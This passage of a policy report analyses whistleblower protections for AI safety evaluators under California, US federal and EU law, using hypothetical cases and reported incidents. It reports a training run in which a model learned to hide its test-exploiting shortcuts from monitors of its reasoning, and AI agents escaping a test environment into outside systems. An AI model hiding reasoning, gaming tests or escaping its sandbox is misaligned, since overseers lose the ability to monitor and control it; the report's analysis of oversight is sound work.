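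Timing is also a problem for the evaluator. When she first tells her manager about the flaw, the company may not have violated anything, and SB 53 protects her only if she has reasonable cause to think that it has, or to fear a catastrophe. If her managers accept that the test was flawed and then repeat the old result in the next system card, anyone who reports the new statement has a much stronger claim to protection. Her lawyer could point out that the California Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally, but this argument has limited force because the text exempts honest statements.

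If she can't rerun the test before complaining, she could at least find out whether other experts share her view. Koivula and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service run by the AI Whistleblower Initiative that lets insiders anonymously ask a panel of experts questions without revealing confidential information.

Federal securities law offers her little protection because nobody knowingly or recklessly misled investors. The contractor law would help only if she could show a specific danger. The text of the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act requires a reasonable belief, so a sincere hunch would not be enough. Luskin describes a looser standard in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writing that a whistleblower would only have to act in good faith. Gitau and colleagues also warn that an employer could use even a cosmetic response to argue that it had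 dealt with the danger appropriately.

A Senate draft could change this. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms. Careless testing might then violate federal law, and the whistleblower bill would protect employees who reported it. A mistake that a careful company could also make would probably remain lawful. The draft would also override state AI laws, so Californians could lose protection under SB 53.

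The Dublin colleague has a much better case, because the AI Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art regardless of what the testers believed. The company would argue that its tools were standard when it ran the test, so he should look for earlier published work that used better tools.

### Case 3: an AI agent wrote the study and nobody checked it

An AI agent designs, runs and writes up a study of whether the company's model can evade monitoring. The published version states that two researchers checked the results. According to the company's logs, one of them had the file open for 40 seconds and the other never opened it.

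Under California law, the dispute would be over whether the falsehood is material, since the statement is false and concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company would say it isn't material, because the results may well be right. The employee could answer that readers had little reason to trust an AI agent's study of an AI model except that people had supposedly checked it, and this argument seems stronger. If the framework promises human review, the company has also broken that promise.

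The manager who approved the text may honestly have believed that the check took place. Whether that belief was reasonable could depend on how easily he could have looked at the logs.

The evaluator probably can't report a danger, because nobody knows whether the study is wrong. She has to base her report on the violation, which an engineer from any other team could also report. If the company asks one of the two researchers to sign a statement that he did the check, section 1102.5 protects his refusal. Gitau and colleagues note that the federal bill has no such protection.

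Federal law mostly doesn't cover this case. Investors are less likely to care who checked one study than whether a model is dangerous. The False Claims Act would apply if the company had falsely certified the human check to win a federal contract. The whistleblower bill would add little unless the company had violated some federal law.

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't explicitly require a person to check each study. But telling the AI Office that two people checked each one, when they didn't, is supplying incorrect information. The Dublin colleague could prove this from the logs without discussing the science.

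### Case 4: the model never leaves the company

Staff write code with an unreleased model that has broad access to the company's systems. A risk assessment concludes that the monitoring system would catch the model if it tried to disable security controls, but the assessors had tested an older, weaker version of the model.

California law is stronger than EU law here. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company tells the Office of Emergency Services in its summary that the monitoring works but doesn't mention which version the assessors tested, the summary is probably misleading, unless the company made an honest and reasonable mistake.

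However, the evaluator may never see the summary. The state must restrict access to people with a specific need to know, and the public can't request a copy. There may be no system card to compare it with either, because SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a company makes a model available to third parties, and lending it to outside evaluators doesn't count. The evaluator would know the assessment was flawed but would have to guess what the company told the state, and a court might not accept a guess as reasonable cause. She would do better to report the danger as well, if she has evidence that the newer model can defeat the monitoring and could cause a catastrophe.

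If the company had never done the assessment, it might have had nothing to summarize, since the duty applies to "any assessment" that exists. An employee would then have to show that the framework promised an assessment.

Existing federal law again offers little protection beyond the contractor statute. The whistleblower bill expressly covers dangers from the "use" of AI, so it doesn't matter that the company has no outside customers for the model.

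The Dublin colleague is in a weak position because the AI Act's duties may not apply to a model that isn't on the EU market. Unless the company planned to use the same assessment to release the model in Europe, he would have to rely on Irish law.

### Case 5: the harm is too small for SB 53

An internal study finds that a model could help someone with little training make a poison that would kill or seriously injure about 20 people in one attack. Managers shelve the study, release the model and publish nothing about the finding.

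SB 53's danger route requires more than 50 victims. LawAI criticizes this threshold because it implies that a risk of 49 deaths isn't bad enough to report. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so the evaluator should check how the study reached its figure. If the figure includes only deaths, the true number of victims may be above the threshold. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, for example, killed 14 people but injured thousands.

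If the estimate is right, the company's silence about it probably doesn't violate SB 53, so her lawyer would look for another law. For example, if the company advertises that its model can't help anyone make a poison, that claim may be false advertising, and section 1102.5 protects reports of any violation of state law. Colleagues in New York or Illinois could report the danger itself.

The federal bill would protect her well because it sets no minimum number of victims, and managers who read a study like this and do nothing have clearly failed to respond. The contractor law has no minimum either.

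In the EU, the company could argue that an attack with 20 victims is not a "systemic" risk. The employee would reply that any user could repeat the attack, so the harm could spread widely. The Code supports his position, because signatories must always consider chemical weapons. He could avoid this dispute if the company had left the study out of the technical documentation it must keep for the AI Office.

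### Case 6: an outside contractor finds the flaw

A developer gives an outside testing group access to its model before release. One of the group's researchers discovers that the developer got its reassuring biology score from a version with much stricter safeguards than the one customers will get. The developer knows this and publishes the score without saying so.

An employee of the developer would be about as well protected as in the first case. SB 53 doesn't cover the outside researcher. Section 1102.5 gives her some protection against her employer, the testing group. In *McVeigh v. Recology* (2013), a California appeals court held that the section protects reports of violations by third parties as well as by the employer. But Section 1102.5 doesn't stop the developer from cutting off the group's access. LawAI notes that evaluation providers have no protection even when they take part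 in a government investigation.

The federal contractor law, the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*, covers employees of subcontractors and people working under personal services contracts. It could therefore protect the researcher if her group was testing the model under a federal contract. A private arrangement between the group and the developer probably wouldn't be enough.

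The whistleblower bill would protect a self-employed tester paid by the developer, but it would not protect the group's researcher from the developer. According to Gitau and colleagues, such groups often work through partnerships rather than paid contracts, so the developer may not pay anyone. They propose covering anyone who is given access to a company's non-public AI system under a written agreement with that company. This would solve most of the problem.

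The Directive protects both the researcher and the group if the group is in the EU, but it would probably not protect a group in Berkeley.

### The answers compared

The table shows how likely the person who finds the flaw is to be protected from retaliation, assuming she has good evidence and uses the right channel.

| | California | Federal law today | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU |
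|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Omitted runs | Yes | Yes, if she wrote to the SEC first and investors would care | Yes, as a report of danger or federal fraud | Yes, if the AI Office got the same account |
| 2. Honest weak test | Doubtful, unless it broke the framework | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably |
| 3. False claim of human checking | Probably | Only if it deceived investors or the government | Probably not | Yes, if the AI Office got the same claim |
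| 4. Internal model | Probably, if the summary was misleading or she can show a catastrophic danger | Contractor law at most | Probably, if the danger is specific | Doubtful before a planned EU release |
| 5. About 20 victims | Probably not | Contractor law at most | Yes | Probably |
| 6. Outside contractor | Only against her own employer | Only under a federal contract | Self-employed testers the developer pays | Yes, if based in the EU |
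| Best recipient | Attorney General | SEC or an inspector general | A federal regulator or Congress | AI Office |
| After a dismissal | Lawsuit and possible injunction | Lawsuit, or a complaint to the inspector general first | Labor Department, then a jury trial; double back pay | Court presumes retaliation; compensation |

Lawyers could disagree about many of these entries. The most important dispute is probably over the contractor law, because several of the federal answers depend on it. Section 4701 of title 10, the version for defense contractors, gives some support to the literal reading, under which the danger need not arise from a federal contract. The section puts danger to public health or safety in a separate paragraph from the kinds of misconduct that must relate to a contract. But the Small Business Administration (SBA) describes the general version as protecting disclosures "about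 a Federal grant or contract". A company would certainly quote that description, although an agency's summary doesn't bind a court.

Another dispute concerns statements that a company later learns are wrong. SB 53 bans making a misleading statement but doesn't explicitly require companies to correct one. If a company publishes a bad result in good faith, learns of the mistake in March and leaves the system card online until December, it could argue that it made the statement only once, before it knew of the mistake. An employee could answer that the company makes the statement again to every new reader. American courts have disagreed for decades about a similar question in securities law.

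### Why the laws reach dishonesty better than error

All three bodies of law offer the evaluator some help if the company hides its bad test runs. If the company honestly trusts a weak test, only EU law gives her a reasonably clear violation to report.

There is a good reason for this. A court can find that a company hid three test runs without deciding how anyone should test for biological weapons, but to find that a test was too weak, it has to choose between experts in a field where methods change every few months. Legislators also had reason to worry about lawsuits against employers over ordinary scientific disagreements. The EU accepted more of that risk by making the state of the art a legal requirement.

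The disadvantage is that a company can reduce its legal exposure by investigating less. If nobody had studied the poison in the fifth case, there would have been no result to suppress and probably nothing to report. SB 53 prevents this only where a company's own framework commits it to investigate.

### The Gemini 4 Argon disclosure

A real case shows that an important error can fall far outside these laws. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. In this run, a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts also acted on the reasoning itself, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcuts.

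According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of terms related to cheating fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

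If Google had said nothing, an employee who wanted to report the mistake would probably have had no protection under California law. Silence isn't a misleading statement, and the run was small and not part of any production model, so it didn't show that a released model was dangerous. If Google had claimed that it never penalizes a model's reasoning, the employee could have called that claim false, but the company would have replied that one small run was immaterial.

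Federal law wouldn't have helped much more. The employee could have used Sarbanes-Oxley only if they had grounds to believe Google was misleading investors. The whistleblower bill would require a specific danger, and a training mistake in an experimental model doesn't qualify by itself. The AI Act generally excludes research on models that never reach the market. An employee in the EU might have had a case if Google had relied on reading Argon's reasoning as a safeguard and ignored the limits this run showed in that method.

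The finding was still valuable because other developers could make the same mistake and misread the result. They learned of it because Google chose to publish it. If Google had advertised the 61% fall as progress on a production model and left out the rise in hidden shortcuts, an employee could have reported a misleading statement, much as in the first case.

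## What has happened to AI company staff who raised safety concerns

AI company staff who went public mostly complained about restrictive contracts, rushed launches and weak monitoring, and rarely about a particular flawed study. Several lost their jobs, and their employers dispute the reasons. No court appears to have decided yet whether any of the dismissals described below was unlawful retaliation.

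### OpenAI's exit agreements

Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million in equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

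OpenAI backed down within days. On 18 May 2024, Altman wrote that the company was already changing its exit documents, that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. The law gave Kokotajlo little to rely on, and he kept his equity because of the press coverage.

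In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower award. Either term would probably have broken the SEC's rule against impeding reports. OpenAI responded that its policies safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action, so the allegation remains untested.

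VentureBeat printed the text of the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024. Its signers, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

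The EU Directive comes close to the last of these, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does. In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

The letter mentioned no flawed study or specific incident, but Kokotajlo described an incident to the New York Times. He said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the test. Microsoft initially denied this, then confirmed it. Companies have rarely confirmed insiders' claims of skipped safety checks, and this one became public through the press.

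Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common sequence at technology companies. Executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer sees a variation in the case of Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team. In 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her case is unusually close to a dispute over safety research, but blocking a paper broke no obvious law, so the law would probably not have protected her for reporting it.

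### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. According to his account, which the blogger thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, he shared a memo about the company's security with the board after a major security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. He says OpenAI told him when it fired him that the memo was the reason he was not just given another warning.

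OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and accused him of leaking. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a sensitive detail. If SB 53 had existed then, he might well have been a covered employee, because the act's list of incidents includes the theft of model weights. He would still have had to connect the poor security to a catastrophe or a violation of the act.

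Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

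Sayidali and colleagues think almost no one could prove that her dismissal was retaliation. This seems too pessimistic, because California's burden of proof favors employees once they show that a protected report contributed to a dismissal. It would probably be harder to show that her report was protected. An adult chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would need reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break some law, such as one that protects children.

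### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California state court. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) summarizes his allegations. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and moved into a leading position within months. He says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Elon Musk's instructions to do proper safety testing and rejected safety mechanisms for the chatbot Grok. Ba fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

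The suit alleges retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law and seeks unspecified damages. Neither Claims Journal nor Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) names the statutes he relies on. SB 53 can't help him because it took effect months after his dismissal. His retaliation claim most likely rests on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, and his wrongful discharge claim on California's rule against firing people for reasons that violate public policy.

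The complaint seems written to fit section 1102.5, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. It says Kim warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. xAI could answer that he was predicting violations rather than reporting them.

The timing helps Kim's case. Section 1102.5 also protects employees whose employer believes they may be about to make a protected report, and a presentation to company leaders could count as one. But Kim would have to show that Ba fired him because of what he had said or was about to say, and the dates alone may not persuade a jury.

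xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The case had only just begun in June, and no court had examined Kim's claims. If xAI fired someone in his position today, that person might also be able to use SB 53 and would not have to show that the company had broken a law.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came from outside the industry. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was OpenAI's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides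 its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said he saw no ambiguity in the documents.

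Published documents were enough to start the argument about the framework's wording. If the Midas Project reads it correctly, OpenAI may have violated the framework even if everyone there acted in good faith.

Outsiders can't easily determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project could only point out that an earlier, less advanced model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. An insider could have told the Attorney General the proxy test results and whether any experts had disagreed. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, so the complaint was still only an allegation at that point.

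### The July 2026 escape

OpenAI itself revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). No whistleblower seems to have been involved. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, filed in November 2026 by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits against OpenAI and other developers, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the escape until days after it happened.

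OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell the public. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, find no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. The SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents covers only public companies. SB 53's duty to report a loss of control to the state applies if someone dies or is injured.

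Voluntary disclosure was also uneven. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but said nothing until independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). By early October, the company had alerted more than 100 outside organizations to misaligned activity by its agents.

OpenAI disclosed the escape, but insiders revealed that staff had warned executives beforehand. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report from 29 September. Two employees had emailed top executives months before the escape to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees say the company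 added no security measures.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that House Democrats have since complained that OpenAI left these warnings out of a 31 August letter to Congress.

The Times saw the messages, so this evidence is stronger than an unsupported recollection, but the employees were giving their own judgment that the monitoring was inadequate. Later evidence supports them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the breach, the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The better monitoring that the two employees wanted might therefore have prevented it. *OpenAI Employees Warned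 About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI punished the two employees for their emails, so a ban on retaliation would not have helped them. SB 53's anonymous internal process might have helped, if it was already in force when they wrote. The law requires a company to pass warnings submitted through that process on to its directors, but this duty doesn't cover an email to an executive.

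### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

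OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described to TechCrunch a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. The company did not say which policies the researchers violated. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research.

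On 8 October, the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled information. They also denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor. Their accounts of the dismissals differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
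- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

No outsider appears to have checked either side's account. The researchers also say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, especially because OpenAI has not explained which conduct was forbidden, but the researchers have a strong interest in the dispute.

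Even if the researchers are right about the facts, whistleblower law may not help them. Bullock, quoted by Nolan, withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were justified, but said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organizations and thought there probably shouldn't be one. A law that protected disclosures to any private group would make it difficult to keep legitimate secrets. But Korbak's case is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. An investigator will learn less if employees think they could be fired for speaking frankly.

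The three would have a better claim if they had also told their managers about a violation of law or a catastrophic danger, and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to defend itself by proving its complaints about how they handled information. All three had posted on X in September to highlight safety concerns or to call for AI companies to pace their development. SB 53 doesn't protect posts like these, though California's separate ban on punishing employees for political activity might.

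Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers". The lawmakers asked OpenAI to explain what the researchers had shared and with whom, and to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

### Company speak-up policies

OpenAI says it already keeps such a promise. After the October letter, a research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company's written policy, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, bans retaliation and tells staff they may go to government agencies.

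Anthropic made more detailed promises in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for severe risks. The company said staff could anonymously report violations of the policy, and could take reports about the officer in charge to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. A few months earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms.

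In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after the press had exposed its exit terms. Publishing a policy makes it easier to hold a company to its promises, but doesn't show how many people use the hotline or what happens to them afterwards. The October dispute also raised the question of how freely staff may talk to evaluators the company has brought in, which a general promise not to retaliate doesn't settle.

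### Public warnings and formal reports since August 2026

The most widely read warning in this period came from Jacob Coxon after he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. His resignation letter on X, which spurred the three senators' work on a bipartisan AI safety bill, drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Congress should "act with urgency".

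The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His letter seems to have influenced politicians more than any of the specific complaints did. But it warns about where the whole technology is heading, so it gives an investigator no test result to check.

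None of the insiders named here appears to have reported to California's Attorney General under SB 53 or to the EU's AI Office. Others may have done so confidentially, which both offices allow. Around the beginning of October, the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both followed months of news about escaped agents, so officials may not have needed a whistleblower to begin. An employee who knows of a flawed study can now report it to investigators who are already looking for evidence.

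## How well whistleblowing exposes bad safety evidence in other industries

The AI industry has had too few whistleblowers to show how often their reports get bad safety evidence corrected. Other industries have had thousands, although most reported fraud rather than mistaken research. Their experience suggests that insiders are among the best sources of information about wrongdoing and that many suffer for reporting it. Whether anyone fixes the problem seems to depend mainly on whether an agency can check their claims.

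### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and 20–30% unjustly lost their jobs. Beri and Baker give ranges because they couldn't establish the facts in every case. Among the 19 cases of ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was about three years, and a quarter lasted eight years or more.

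Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside. These figures may understate how often internal reporting works, because an employee whose manager listens and quietly fixes the problem doesn't become a notable whistleblower.

The same bias affects the other figures. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful and mostly famous cases, so they can't say how often whistleblowing succeeds. The retaliation rate in their sample may also be higher than the rate among whistleblowers in general, since a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous. The finding about insiders is probably the most reliable, because outsiders rarely know enough to report anything.

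### How fraud comes to light

A larger study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), looked at frauds instead of whistleblowers. It covered all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had revealed each one. In the 2007 version, employees revealed 19%, more than industry regulators (16%), the media (14%), auditors (14%) or the SEC (6%).

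Employees did better than any of the professionals, but they revealed fewer than one fraud in five. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud discovered only 35% of the cases, and afterwards their share rose to slightly more than half. The new law may have caused this, although the collapse of Enron had also made people more suspicious. The study includes only frauds that were discovered, so it can't show what share of all frauds come to light through employees.

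*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, reports a bigger role for insiders. ACFE members submitted 2,402 cases that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. A typical fraud had lasted 12 months before it was discovered.

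These are frauds against the employer, such as fake invoices and stolen stock. The employer is the victim, so it usually wants to know about them. A company with a flawed safety study may not want to know about the flaws, because the study lets it release a model sooner. ACFE's figures therefore probably overstate how well tips would expose flawed AI safety research, and they can't show how many frauds went unreported.

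### Rewards and retaliation complaints

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. Its program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. In the 2024 financial year, the agency received about 24,980 tips and 47 people received awards. These figures show how many tips an agency has to sort through to find the useful ones, but they aren't a success rate, because cases take years and the SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. Critics consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people far too small for the job.

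It is harder to tell how many of those people would have come forward without the money. Dyck and colleagues found that financial incentives helped expose frauds against the government, where whistleblowers can sue for a share of what the government recovers. They also found that these incentives did not lead to more frivolous lawsuits. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that also found rewards encourage reporting. In their own sample, money was a motive in only 27% of cases, but just four of the whistleblowers had used a legal process that could have paid them.

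This is fairly good evidence that rewards bring in reports of fraud. They would probably do less to expose flawed safety research, because they are usually a share of a penalty. SB 53 offers no reward. Even if California adopted the SEC's top rate of 30%, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 for each violation, far less than Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Someone who reported a danger that involved no violation of the law would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

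Employees who complain of retaliation to the US Labor Department rarely win a ruling. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. He reported in 2007 that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage, an investigation by the department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and 6.5% of appeals. Many lost on legal points, such as whether the act covered them, so the low rate doesn't show that their warnings were wrong. Some employees who settled may also have got much of what they wanted. The figures are old, but they matter for AI because employees would file complaints under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with the same department.

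### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian startup once valued at $9 billion, told investors that its machines could run more than 200 tests on tiny amounts of blood. Erika Cheung joined its laboratory in October 2013 after graduating from university. Part of her job was to check that tests on the Edison, the company's own device, gave accurate results.

Cheung later testified at the fraud trial of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, she said a month after she started, an Edison failed its quality-control checks for vitamin D. Under the lab's rules, she could not use it for patients. An employee then left out some of the data so that the device seemed to pass, and the lab tested a patient's sample on it. Cheung said staff often discarded inconvenient results as outliers, and nobody had defined the term. An AI developer that publishes seven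 good test runs and omits three bad ones does much the same thing.

Cheung raised the problem with colleagues, managers and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's second most senior executive. Balwani asked what qualified her to raise concerns and whether she wanted to work there. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that in April 2014 her colleague Tyler Shultz sent Holmes a long email about the lab's practices. Cheung and Tyler also had dinner with Tyler's grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board, and told him that what the company was telling him was untrue. He dismissed their concerns, and Cheung resigned that month.

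Regulators inspected Theranos's lab in December 2013 and cited several problems, according to Fortune (2016), but the company kept testing patients. In 2015 Cheung spoke to a Wall Street Journal reporter and received a threatening letter from the company's lawyers. Around the same time, she began talking to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates laboratories.

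Inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) finished a visit to Theranos's lab on 20 November 2015. *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter from CMS to the company, describes the visit as a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was at least partly a response to a complaint, though the letter doesn't name the complainant. CMS found five serious failures to comply with federal rules, one of which put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to Fortune, the inspectors also found that 29% of quality-control checks on the company's devices in October 2014 fell outside Theranos's own acceptable range.

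Theranos sent CMS a long defense. For several of the problems, the company wrote "No patient impact is expected" without explaining how it knew. It also cited documents it hadn't included. CMS rejected the defense in March 2016. Theranos later voided every result from its own machines and closed its labs under a settlement.

The inspection didn't confirm everything that insiders had reportedly alleged. Theranos pointed out that CMS had made no findings on some claims in the press, including that an employee had deleted quality-control data and that managers had told staff to keep testing patients despite signs of trouble. But CMS could act without proving any of this, because a lab with unreliable tests breaks the rules whatever its managers intended. Intent became an issue later, in the criminal cases, where juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022. A federal appeals court upheld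 the convictions in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025).

Cheung's account was useful to CMS because its inspectors could enter the lab, read the quality-control records and compare them with a legal standard. The company also needed a federal certificate to operate, so it couldn't ignore the inspectors' findings. Of the bodies that receive reports about AI, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having such powers.

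Even with a capable regulator, two years passed between Cheung's first warning and the inspection, and patients received unreliable results in the meantime. A frontier developer can release several models in that time.

### OceanGate

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, which had an experimental carbon-fiber hull. The submersible imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. More than five years before, David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, had warned that an earlier version was unsafe.

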